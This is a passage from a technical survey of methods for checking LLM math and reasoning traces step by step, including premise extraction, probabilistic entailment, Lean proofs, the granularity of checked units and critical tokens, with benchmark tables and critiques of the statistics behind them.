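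OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors in PERL. Two members of the team checked about 10% of the data by hand and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 of 71 cases and with the error labels in 5. With a sample that small, the true error rate for the error labels could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. PERL has 2,134 correct steps, 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors, so nearly half of the wrong steps inherited their mistake from earlier steps.

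Large models found most of the premises when they listed them all at once. The table shows percentages for two of the four collections:

| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 81.3 | 96.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.4 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 | 65.6 | 82.4 | 51.0 |
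| GPT-4o mini | 86.2 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

On MATH, about three in ten of the premises that the best models listed were unnecessary by o1-preview's standard. That standard was probably lenient, because when human checkers disagreed with o1-preview, it had usually listed too many premises.

The main test asked each model to label every step as correct, a native error or an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues put the gain from using premises at 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results vary more than that, from a loss of 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a gain of 17 for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K. The next table breaks down accuracy on the GSM8K solutions with natural errors:

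| Model | What it read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | premises it had extracted | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises it had extracted | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The largest gains are for accumulation errors, and much of that improvement may come from the traversal. When a model reads all the earlier steps, it has to choose between the error types in a single answer. With PARC, it answers two simpler questions, and a program works out which steps inherited a mistake. Because the prompts and the division of labour change along with the context, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from removing irrelevant text. For finding only the first error, the results for native errors matter more,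 and GPT-4o gained 7 points on those.

Better premise extraction would not have helped much. GPT-4o's accuracy over all GSM8K solutions was 79.8% with its own premises and 78.7% with the reference premises from o1-preview. On MetaMathQA, the reference premises helped by about 3 points. The harder part is judging whether a step follows from premises the model already has.

The method also raised more false alarms. On correct MATH solutions, Llama 3.1 8B judged 90.6% of steps correctly when it read everything and 51.0% when it read only premises. GPT-4o mini fell from 93.4% to 71.9% and GPT-4o from 98.6% to 91.8%. Even GPT-4o's drop is serious for anyone who wants to accept or reject whole solutions. If false alarms hit steps independently, a correct seven-step solution would have no false alarms 90% of the time at 98.6% accuracy per step, but only 55% of the time at 91.8%. The real loss is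 probably smaller, because the traversal passes a false alarm on to every step that depends on it, so the alarms cluster in fewer solutions.

Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. When GPT-4o checked each GSM8K step against its premises, it labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions with natural errors. The gap was similar when it read all the earlier steps instead. This supports the doubt about PRMBench scores.

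PERL's solutions average 7.3 steps, and the longest path of dependencies typically runs through about six of them. Most steps build on the ones just before, so there is little irrelevant text to remove. A reasoning model's trace of several thousand tokens would contain much more, but its premises would also be harder to find. Such traces also contain corrections, such as "step 2 is wrong, it should be 72". If an extractor listed step 2 as a premise because the correction mentions it, the traversal would label the correction as an accumulation error.

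### When a premise may be false

PARC gives every step a yes-or-no verdict, so one wrong verdict early on can change the labels of all the steps that depend on it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), which uses probabilities instead. ARES separates base claims, which the problem supplies, from derived claims, which the model wrote. An entailment model returns the probability E(P, h) that premises P justify claim h. The entailment model can be a language model that chooses one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which a program converts to numbers between 1 and 0.

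ARES goes through the trace many times. On each pass it scores the first derived claim against the base claims and then keeps the claim with a probability equal to its score. It scores the second derived claim against the claims it has kept, and so on to the end. A claim that scores 0.1 therefore serves as a premise on about one pass in ten. The average of a claim's scores estimates its entailment stability:

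τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(Cα, claim k)

Here α is one possible selection of earlier claims, Cα is the set of claims in that selection, and Pr(α) is the probability that a pass keeps exactly those claims. With twenty earlier claims, there are more than a million possible selections, so ARES samples them.

Suppose the entailment model gives step 2 of the pen trace a score of 0.10, and gives step 3 a score of 0.95 with step 2 in its input and 0.05 without it. The stability of step 3 is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. A verifier that reads all the earlier steps would score step 3 at 0.95. Step 4 follows from the problem alone, so its score stays high.

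Where PARC selects premises for relevance, ARES selects them for soundness. It leaves irrelevant claims in the context as long as they seem justified.

The method comes with a theorem about the number of passes. For m derived claims, if the number of passes N is at least

ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score lies within ε of the true average. Ten claims with ε and δ both at 0.1 require 265 passes. You and colleagues call this a certified guarantee of soundness, which goes further than the theorem does. It limits only the error that comes from sampling. If the entailment model confidently accepts a false step, more passes bring the estimate closer to the same wrong score. The theorem also does not limit the number of wrong verdicts, which depends on a threshold that the team tuned on labelled examples.

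You et al. tested ARES with GPT-4o mini as the entailment model. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sound claims and the F1 for unsound ones, so their DeltaBench scores are not comparable with those He et al. reported.

| Benchmark | ARES | Each claim judged from all earlier claims | Whole trace judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
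| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |

The last two benchmarks are designed to contain long chains of inherited errors. In ClaimTrees, a trace derives one symbol from another by rules, such as "from H3, derive AZ". One of these rules does not exist, which makes every later step unsound. In CaptainCookRecipes, an ingredient is missing, and all the cooking steps that need it fail. On ClaimTrees traces of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89 or above, while the other methods dropped to between 30 and 40.

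On the two established benchmarks, ARES performs as well as the best alternative. You et al. explain that errors spread less in that data and that the labels do not always mark the steps that inherit them. When they inserted errors that no later step depended on into ClaimTrees, all the methods did equally well. ARES therefore seems to have an advantage only on inherited errors. These make up almost half of the wrong steps in PERL, so they are common in natural solutions, but finding the first error in a trace does not require identifying them.

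The result also depends on the entailment model. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES led only on ClaimTrees and scored 49.8 on DeltaBench. With the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the entailment model, ARES scored 73.6 on PRMBench, slightly below the reward model's own 74.9. On ten-step ClaimTrees traces, ARES raised the score from 59.4 to 73.3. ARES also needs a trace that is already divided into claims, and it cannot identify which part of a claim is wrong.

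### Claims in a proof language

The strictest way to check a claim against its premises is to prove it from them. In the programming language Lean, users state the premises and conclusion formally, and the compiler accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules. For step 2 of the pen trace, the premises would be that there are 36 pens and that each costs $2, and the conclusion would be that they cost $74. Lean would instead accept a proof that they do not cost $74. Step 3 would pass, because a formal check, like any other check against premises, only tests whether a claim follows from the premises it is given.

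*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate individual steps into Lean statements. If a step rewrites an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the conclusion. A second model then tries to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, the proof succeeded, or the proof failed. A failed proof is weak evidence against a step, because the translation may have turned a sound step into a false statement or the prover may have run out of attempts. *Safe* therefore uses a small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution, and combines it with the score of a process reward model.

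*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that handles both problems better. It lets a model call Lean during reasoning to check the steps the model selects as critical. A second model translates each of these steps into Lean. If the translation compiles, the system translates it back into ordinary language, and the reasoning model compares this version with the original. A prover then tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and the reasoning model receives the result, which is proved, refuted or inconclusive. The system stores proved steps in a memory and retrieves the three most relevant as premises for the next check. A wrong result such as the 74 should therefore never become a premise, much as ARES tends to drop unsound claims.

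With this help, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH and from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2, a more advanced collection of problems. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, it rose from 50% to 70%, a gain of six problems. A majority vote among five ordinary solutions reached 60%. The memory's contribution is less certain. Without it, the older DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on AIME, a loss of two problems, and from 97.4% to 97.0% on MATH.

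Translation into Lean is a bottleneck. On HARDMath2, with four proof attempts per statement, increasing translation attempts from one to four raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With one translation attempt, increasing proof attempts from one to 16 added only one percentage point. In an audit of DeepSeek-V3.2's steps, human experts judged 86% of the translations faithful for MATH and 80% for AIME, even after the back-translation check. A Lean proof of an unfaithful translation is not evidence that the original step is correct. The prover found proofs for 87% of the translated MATH steps and 76% of the AIME ones. If it were equally likely to prove faithful and unfaithful translations, about 61% of the translated AIME steps would have both a faithful translation and a proof.

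The gaps match the contents of Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, which has over 56,000 entries for algebra and about 5,800 for geometry. Of 50 AIME steps that the prover could neither prove nor refute, 14 involved geometry, compared with 6 of 50 that the system handled correctly. Ospanov and colleagues measured final answers, not how often a refuted step was the first error, so their results do not show how well the system locates mistakes. Checking each calculation would also fail to catch a misread problem. In the version of the pen trace that wrongly discounts the shipping charge too, Lean would confirm that 90% of $77 is $69.30.

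Asking a model to write one formal proof of its whole solution works much less well. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this on two sets of logic problems, with a model that wrote a Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. The proofs passed in 13.8% of cases on one set and 4.4% on the other. Those that passed often consisted of a single automated command that had little to do with the written steps, so they could confirm the conclusion without checking the reasoning.

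*LeanPRM* (2026) prevents such shortcuts by requiring an explanation in ordinary language for each small Lean step. It uses these pairs of steps and explanations to train a verifier for written proofs. If Lean rejects a proof because a step is false, unjustified or incomplete, the first step that fails is labelled as the error. Lean syntax errors need separate treatment because they don't show whether the mathematics is wrong.

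## Experiments that change the size of the checked unit

A verifier has less to overlook in a single claim than in a page of reasoning. But splitting a trace into smaller units requires more checks, and each check could wrongly reject a correct unit.

### How false alarms add up

As a hypothetical example, suppose a verifier accepts each correct unit with probability 0.95 and its verdicts are independent. A correct trace passes only if all n of its units pass, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 0.81 for a trace cut into 4 blocks, 0.60 for 10 steps and 0.13 for 40 claims.

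In practice, false alarms on one trace often share a cause, such as unusual notation, so they cluster. The middle column of the next table assumes that the verifier accepts 99% of correct units in four out of five traces and 79% in the fifth, which still averages 95%. The last column assumes that all verdicts on a trace agree.

| Units in a correct trace | Independent verdicts | Clustered false alarms | Identical verdicts |
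|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 steps | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 40 claims | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

False alarms also make errors harder to locate. A verifier that stops at its first rejection can locate an error only if it accepts every unit before it. If verdicts are independent and the verifier accepts a correct unit 95% of the time and rejects a wrong one 90% of the time, it locates an error in the sixth of ten steps with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.90, or 70%. For an error in the 21st of 40 claims, the probability is 32%.

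The calculation assumes the verifier is equally reliable at every unit size, although a short claim should be easier to judge than a long block. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) builds this into its model, where accuracy never falls as checks become finer. The only drawback of finer checks is then that they use computation that could otherwise generate candidate solutions. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studies a similar trade-off during search, where frequent checks use more computation but discard bad continuations earlier. However, reliability has to improve a lot for finer checks to cause no extra false alarms. Going from 10 steps to 40 claims would require the false-alarm rate per unit to drop from 5% to about 1.3%.

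*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives a comparable condition for a person with a fixed budget of effort. Splitting a check leaves less effort for each part, so it helps only if the parts together are sufficiently less demanding than the whole. Badly placed cuts can make the parts harder to judge. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), process reward models sometimes penalize valid partial steps because the cut falls at an awkward point. This problem is especially severe in code.

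### Choosing the unit and its context separately

*Graph of Verification* (GoV; Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the size of the unit and the amount of earlier text shown with it as two separate choices. GoV arranges the statements of a trace in a dependency graph and checks each one after the statements it depends on. For example, it could check the steps of the pen trace in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 4, 1, 2, 3, 5. It can merge consecutive statements in the order into a block if they form a complete piece of reasoning, as steps 1 and 2 do. It stops at the first unit the verifier rejects and reports that unit as the first error. If the whole trace is one block, GoV is the same as ordinary whole-trace checking.

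Fang and colleagues tested the smallest unit on Number Triangle Summation. A trace starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds each adjacent pair to form the next row, until one number remains. They generated 500 traces for each starting length and corrupted about half of them by changing one digit in one sum, which carried the error into later rows. GoV checked each addition in a call containing only that addition. The table gives F1 as defined in ProcessBench.

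| Verifier | Unit | 1 addition | 6 additions | 15 additions | 28 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | whole trace | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | single addition | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | whole trace | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | single addition | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

An F1 of 98.1 means that the larger model accepted at least 96% of the correct traces. Each trace has 28 additions, so if the verdicts are independent, the model must have accepted more than 99.8% of correct additions. False alarms are rare here because an addition is unambiguous and the model can check it without context. The corrupted traces contain only wrong sums, so the test avoids a weakness of checking additions alone. The verifier would accept a step that copied a number wrongly from the row above and then added correctly.

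For the free-form solutions in ProcessBench, GoV used paragraphs as blocks and showed the verifier all the paragraphs it had already accepted. Zheng and colleagues had marked these same paragraphs as steps, so GoV's blocks are no larger than the units in other step-by-step methods. On the OlympiadBench problems, Qwen2.5-32B located 22.4% of errors when it read whole traces and 55.0% with GoV, but its accuracy on correct traces fell from 90.0% to 79.9%.

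When the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 checked smaller parts of a trace instead of reading it all at once, its accuracy on correct OlympiadBench traces rose from 46.0% to 74.9%. A weak model can therefore raise more false alarms when it reads the whole trace at once. Llama 3.3 70B did not improve on school arithmetic, where its F1 was 78.6 with either method.

Fang and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning suits small units with minimal context, while ordinary prose suits larger blocks with more context. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they changed the unit, context and task together and did not compare block sizes on the same traces.

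### Checking single claims with short verdicts

*NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits steps into single claims. Its method, Node-wise Consistency Verification, gives a verifier the problem and the claims accepted so far, and the verifier checks whether the next claim is correct. It answers in at most four tokens, without written reasoning. NCV normally runs each check three times and combines the answers.

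With Qwen2.5-32B, average F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench was 45.2 for one written check of the whole trace and 49.3 for a majority vote among eight such checks. Checking each claim separately scored 54.9 with one short verdict per claim, 61.4 with three short verdicts, and 69.0 with three checks that included written reasoning. Splitting the trace into claims helped more than repeating the whole check, even when the model gave short verdicts without written reasoning.

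Zhang and colleagues report 28.1 tokens per trace for the three short verdicts, compared with 177.4 for one whole-trace check and 1,619.2 for eight. These counts appear to cover only the text the verifier writes. NCV must also repeat the problem and earlier claims in the input for every claim, and that text alone would normally exceed 28 tokens. Such input also adds up in GoV, where checking the 400 school arithmetic traces by paragraph raised input from about 211,000 tokens to 579,000, and the total cost was 3.6 times that of whole-trace checking.

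The same model and traces allow a rough comparison of GoV's steps with NCV's claims. Each cell gives accuracy on correct traces, accuracy on erroneous traces and F1.

| Problems for Qwen2.5-32B | Whole trace | Step (GoV) | Claim (NCV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.9 / 43.0 / 59.8 | 94.3 / 66.6 / 78.1 | 94.8 / 67.6 / 78.9 |
| MATH | 95.6 / 33.3 / 49.4 | 89.1 / 61.4 / 72.7 | 83.3 / 66.7 / 74.0 |
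| OlympiadBench | 90.0 / 22.4 / 35.9 | 79.9 / 55.0 / 65.2 | 69.3 / 55.8 / 61.9 |

On OlympiadBench, the two methods located about the same share of errors, but NCV rejected about 11 percentage points more of the correct solutions. This fits the false-alarm arithmetic, but the methods also differ in their prompts and number of verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues note that many steps contain only one claim. They also describe the NCV column inconsistently, attributing its average of 69.0 to short verdicts in the main results but to written reasoning in the ablation.

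NCV did not help every model. On GSM8K, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's F1 from 78.6 to 70.5.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

GoV and NCV both report the first rejected unit as the first error. This assumes that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the preceding steps, an assumption stated explicitly in *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of learned verifiers. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption often fails because a wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear. The paper distinguishes an error's origin, the step that introduced it, from its exposure, the point where a verifier can notice that something is wrong.

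One medical trace addresses what damaged the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe genetic risk and immune cells. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells make insulin. GoV marked step 5 as the first error, while Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), marked step 2.

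PRO applies two tests to each block. The incoming test asks whether the problem and the accepted earlier blocks support the block. The outgoing test asks whether the block provides a valid basis for the next one. If Iᵢ and Oᵢ are 1 when block i passes these tests and 0 when it fails, then:

first rejection = the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0

earliest exposure = the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0

The last block has no successor, so it passes the outgoing test automatically.

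Wang and colleagues prove that the earliest exposure never comes after the first rejection, because every rejection also counts as an exposure. It comes earlier if, before any rejection, a block passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one. They also prove that a rule that uses only incoming verdicts cannot always find the earliest exposure. They take two traces in which every block passes the incoming test. In one trace, block 1 fails the outgoing test, and in the other, no block does. The rule must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

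These results follow almost directly from including the outgoing test in the definition of exposure. They do not show that a verifier reading only earlier text must miss the origin. In the pen trace, a reader can see the mistake in "36 × 2 = 74" without reading further. The earliest exposure may also come before the origin. Step 1 of the pen trace is correct but fails the outgoing test because it does not support the 74 in step 2.

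When a block passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that block and the next into finer units and checks them again. It records the position of the inconsistency only if the inconsistency remains after this second check. The rest of the trace stays in its original blocks, which limits the number of extra checks.

To find where the error began, PRO then has a model list at most five candidate blocks, including the recorded position. The model rewrites each block and repeats the two tests on the new version. PRO uses a final prompt to choose among the candidates based on the test results, their order and the surrounding text. Testing a rewritten block can mislead when the error has already spread to later steps. If PRO changed the 74 in step 2 to 72, the discount of 7.40 in step 3 would no longer follow, so the correct repair could fail the outgoing test.

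### Four methods on arithmetic and medical traces

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with whole-trace checking, PARC (which extracts each step's premises) and GoV. They used the 400 GSM8K traces from ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, half unmodified and half with a planted error. Each cell gives accuracy on correct traces, accuracy on erroneous traces and the F1 calculated from them.

| Traces | Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
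|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | whole trace | 98.5 / 45.9 / 62.6 | 93.3 / 65.7 / 77.1 | 79.3 / 80.7 / 80.0 | 94.3 / 68.6 / 79.4 |
| GSM8K | PARC | 83.9 / 58.0 / 68.6 | 75.1 / 68.6 / 71.7 | 82.9 / 77.8 / 80.3 | 89.1 / 63.8 / 74.3 |
| GSM8K | GoV | 94.8 / 68.1 / 79.3 | 97.4 / 71.0 / 82.1 | 95.3 / 79.7 / 86.8 | 93.3 / 68.6 / 79.1 |
| GSM8K | PRO | 94.3 / 68.1 / 79.1 | 90.7 / 76.8 / 83.2 | 95.3 / 80.7 / 87.4 | 92.8 / 70.5 / 80.1 |
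| Medical | whole trace | 98.7 / 17.8 / 30.1 | 84.9 / 27.1 / 41.1 | 33.3 / 44.9 / 38.3 | 95.6 / 11.6 / 20.6 |
| Medical | PARC | 88.0 / 25.3 / 39.3 | 78.2 / 35.6 / 48.9 | 68.4 / 23.6 / 35.1 | 89.3 / 17.8 / 29.7 |
| Medical | GoV | 81.8 / 27.6 / 41.2 | 80.4 / 28.9 / 42.5 | 59.1 / 33.8 / 43.0 | 88.4 / 12.4 / 21.8 |
| Medical | PRO | 71.1 / 40.0 / 51.2 | 72.4 / 38.2 / 50.0 | 48.9 / 42.2 / 45.3 | 86.7 / 27.1 / 41.3 |

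On GSM8K, PRO's F1 was only 0.6 points higher than GoV's on average. GoV scored higher with Qwen2.5-32B, but the difference was a single correct trace. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more errors than GoV but also rejected 13 more correct traces.

The advantage was much larger on the medical traces, at about 10 points of F1 on average, but so was the increase in correct traces rejected. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 28 more errors than GoV and rejected 24 more correct traces. It accepted 71.1% of correct traces, compared with 98.7% for whole-trace checking. This would be a poor trade-off where most traces are correct, but F1 doesn't reflect that because it weights accuracy on erroneous and correct traces equally, however rare errors are.

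DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved differently. On GSM8K, whole-trace checking and PRO located the same share of errors, and PRO did better only because it raised fewer false alarms. Whole-trace checking also rejected two thirds of the correct medical traces, more than any method that divided the traces. The arithmetic therefore predicts the effect of smaller units only if the verifier is about equally reliable on units of every size.

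The results for PARC need particular caution. Wang and colleagues report that it accepted 75.1% of correct GSM8K traces with Qwen2.5-72B, while Fang and colleagues give 97.8% for the same model and collection, a figure they took from a public rebuttal by PARC's developers. A gap this large suggests the implementation matters as much as the method.

An ablation on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-32B removed parts of PRO:

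| Version | Accuracy on erroneous traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| No outgoing test | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| No refinement | 50.7 | 64.5 |
| No final choice among candidates | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| None of the three | 56.3 | 68.6 |

Removing refinement alone lowered F1 from 79.1 to 64.5, below the score of the version with none of the three parts. The outgoing test therefore seems to hurt performance unless PRO re-examines the places it flags. Judging from the F1 scores, accuracy on correct traces also fell from 94.3% to about 88.6%, so refinement reduced false alarms as well as improving localization. Removing refinement removes both the finer units and the second check, so the ablation doesn't show whether the finer units helped or only the second check did. It also doesn't show that PRO's extra parts beat simple forward checking, since GoV uses none of them and scored 79.3 with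 the same model.

Wang and colleagues also used Number Triangle Summation, with Llama 3.3 70B. PRO trailed GoV by one point for a single addition and led by 10 points for 28 additions, 56.5 to 46.6. They attribute the growing gap to the distance between where an error occurs and where it becomes visible. This explanation is doubtful, because a wrong sum is visible in the addition where it occurs. PRO also makes more checks, which may account for some of the gain.

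### Stronger verifiers and explicit structure

Most of the verifiers in these experiments are open models from 2024. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested finer checks with more capable models in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their progressive method checks a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof as soon as one check finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, using up to seven checks per proof raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (implied by the reported F1) to 81.6%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. Rejecting a faulty proof counted as correct even if the verifier had not located the error.

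Huang and colleagues then examined samples of up to 20 supposed false alarms per model. In 9 of GPT-5's 20 cases, the model had found a critical error that the human graders missed. In another 9 it had found a minor error, and in the remaining 2 there was no real error. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The samples are small and the team judged its own method's output, but the contrast between models is large. When the verifier is strong, some of the apparent loss of accuracy on traces labeled correct may come from mistakes in the labels.

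In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) divide a proof into blocks that follow the structure of its argument. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. A verifier checks each module separately, assuming the results cited in the module are correct. Another model call, the calibrator, then selects the objections that matter and assigns them to steps in the original proof.

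They ran this method and whole-proof checking eight times each on the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini, and counted a step as flagged if any of the eight runs flagged it. Both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct ones. So smaller units don't have to cause more false alarms if each unit contains what the verifier needs and a later stage filters the objections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly uses one component to propose many possible errors and another to check each against the full solution.

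Barkallah and colleagues also graded the original steps one by one, either with the full solution visible or in isolation. Both variants had a worse balance of precision and recall than the full method, so separate checking alone did not produce its results. Checking the rewritten proof in a single call still worked better than checking the original proof, so stating the premises and conclusions helped even without smaller units. On 16 research-level proofs containing 24 errors, one run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors and whole-proof checking found 54%, a difference of about three errors, at nearly equal precision.

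The best unit probably depends on how structured the text is. Single additions are easy to isolate and check, while a sentence from a medical explanation may depend on much of what precedes it. But the evidence is mixed on whether giving the verifier more context helps with loosely structured text. PARC, which shows the verifier only premises, beat GoV on the medical traces with two of the four models.

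Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because with about 200 erroneous traces per set, an accuracy near 70% could be off by six points in either direction. That is more than most of the differences between GoV and PRO on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues come closest to testing size directly, because they varied the length of the chunks checked within the same proofs. Shorter chunks tended to improve error detection, though the benefit depended on the dataset. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the verifier found the step containing the error.

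## Replacing, resampling and training on single tokens

A verifier can judge a step or a claim by reading it. A token is harder to judge, because "74" is neither true nor false until it appears in "36 × 2 = 74". Most work on tokens therefore measures how much the choice of one token changes the chance of a right answer. In principle, replacing a single token is the most precise repair, since it keeps all the text before that token.

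### Finding critical tokens with rollouts

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, cut wrong solutions by Llama 3 8B, a small model, after every token in turn. From each cut, they ran 64 rollouts, checking continuations against the known answer as Math-Shepherd does for steps. A critical token is the first one that meets two conditions: no continuation from it succeeds, and fewer than 5% succeed from any later token. The pen trace might give these counts, invented for illustration:

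| Trace cut after | Continuations that reach $69.80, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36 pens" | 51 |
| "36 × 2 =" | 44 |
| "36 × 2 = 74" | 0 |
| "The discount is" | 2 |
| "The discount is 7.40" | 0 |

Here 74 is the critical token. The 7.40 also has a count of zero, but it comes later.

The team found a critical token in all 100 of the wrong MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of the 100 from GSM8K. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the success rate normally falls to zero by the time the model has written its wrong final answer. The definition also allows small drops, since a token qualifies even if only one continuation in 64 succeeded just before it.

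Replacing the tokens is a better test. Lin and colleagues cut each trace just before the critical token, blocked that token and let the model choose another. A single continuation then reached the right answer about 30% of the time, and at least one of 64 did so on more than 90% of problems. With the critical token in place, both figures are zero by definition. Comparing against zero exaggerates the benefit of blocking the token, because cutting at the same point without blocking anything would also have corrected some traces. If the model chose the critical token half the time, for example, about 15% of unrestricted continuations would succeed.

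*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison on 100 wrong GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing critical tokens produced a right answer more often than sampling whole new solutions did. In both experiments, finding the critical tokens required knowing the right answers.

### Critical tokens and wrong tokens

Lin and colleagues compared the critical token in each trace with the token that human annotators had marked as the error:

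| Position of the critical token | GSM8K traces | MATH traces |
|---|---|---|
| at the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| before it | 33 | 56 |
| after it | 32 | 31 |

If the critical token comes after the error, the model could still recover for a while after making it. A critical token that comes before the error can be part of a correct statement, as in an example from Shi and colleagues. In their problem, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators are men, and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model first said, correctly, that it must find the number of women and multiply it by five, but it then counted all 3,000 remaining spectators as women. When the team replaced the word for women in the opening sentence with "remaining", the model set up the right equation and found 2,500 children.

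The critical token therefore need not be the first false statement, and it depends on the model, as rollout labels for steps do. If a reasoning model recovered from the 74 in a third of its continuations, the 74 would not be a critical token for that model, even though it is still wrong.

### A cheaper estimate from two models

Rollouts took about 581,000 generated tokens per GSM8K solution and 7.6 million per MATH solution. To avoid this cost, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on its own correct solutions and the other on wrong solutions that reached the most common wrong answers. Both copies then read a wrong solution and give each token a probability, P⁺ from the first copy and P⁻ from the second. The method, called contrastive estimation, combines them into a score s:

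log s = (1 + β) log P⁺ − β log P⁻ − log Z

The team set β to 1, so s is proportional to (P⁺)² / P⁻, and Z rescales the scores to sum to one over the vocabulary. A low score suggests a critical token. If the copies gave the token "74" probabilities of 0.1 (P⁺) and 0.5 (P⁻), its score before rescaling would be 0.02. If both gave a harmless token 0.9, its score before rescaling would be 0.9.

Lin and colleagues estimate that their method uses 0.002% of the compute that rollouts need. However, they count reading a whole solution as generating one token, and they omit the 64 solutions per problem that they sampled to train the copies. Their figures imply that a GSM8K solution has about 135 tokens. Counting tokens for both methods gives roughly 2%, which is still about a fiftyfold saving.

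They used the scores in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the correct one more likely and the wrong one less likely. Because the two share much of their wording, DPO can make the correct solution less likely too. The new version, cDPO, weights each token of the wrong solution by 1 − s, so most of the penalty falls on likely critical tokens. The table gives average accuracy for three Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Math models:

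| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| correct solutions only | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO, from two starting points | 70.5 and 71.3 | 29.4 and 30.5 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

RPO adds a term to DPO that keeps the correct solutions likely, but it does not score tokens. This term accounts for most of the improvement over DPO. cDPO adds another one or two points, though only 0.4 for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. These results support the token scores only indirectly, because they do not test whether contrastive estimation picks the same tokens as rollouts.

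### Tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, dropped the need for known answers. They looked for forking tokens, where choosing a different likely token leads to very different final answers, whether right or wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote one response to a question, and the team recorded the likely alternatives at each position. They then sampled continuations from each alternative and had a second model extract the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is the average over the candidate tokens w, weighted by their probabilities:

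oₜ = Σ P(w) × oₜ,w
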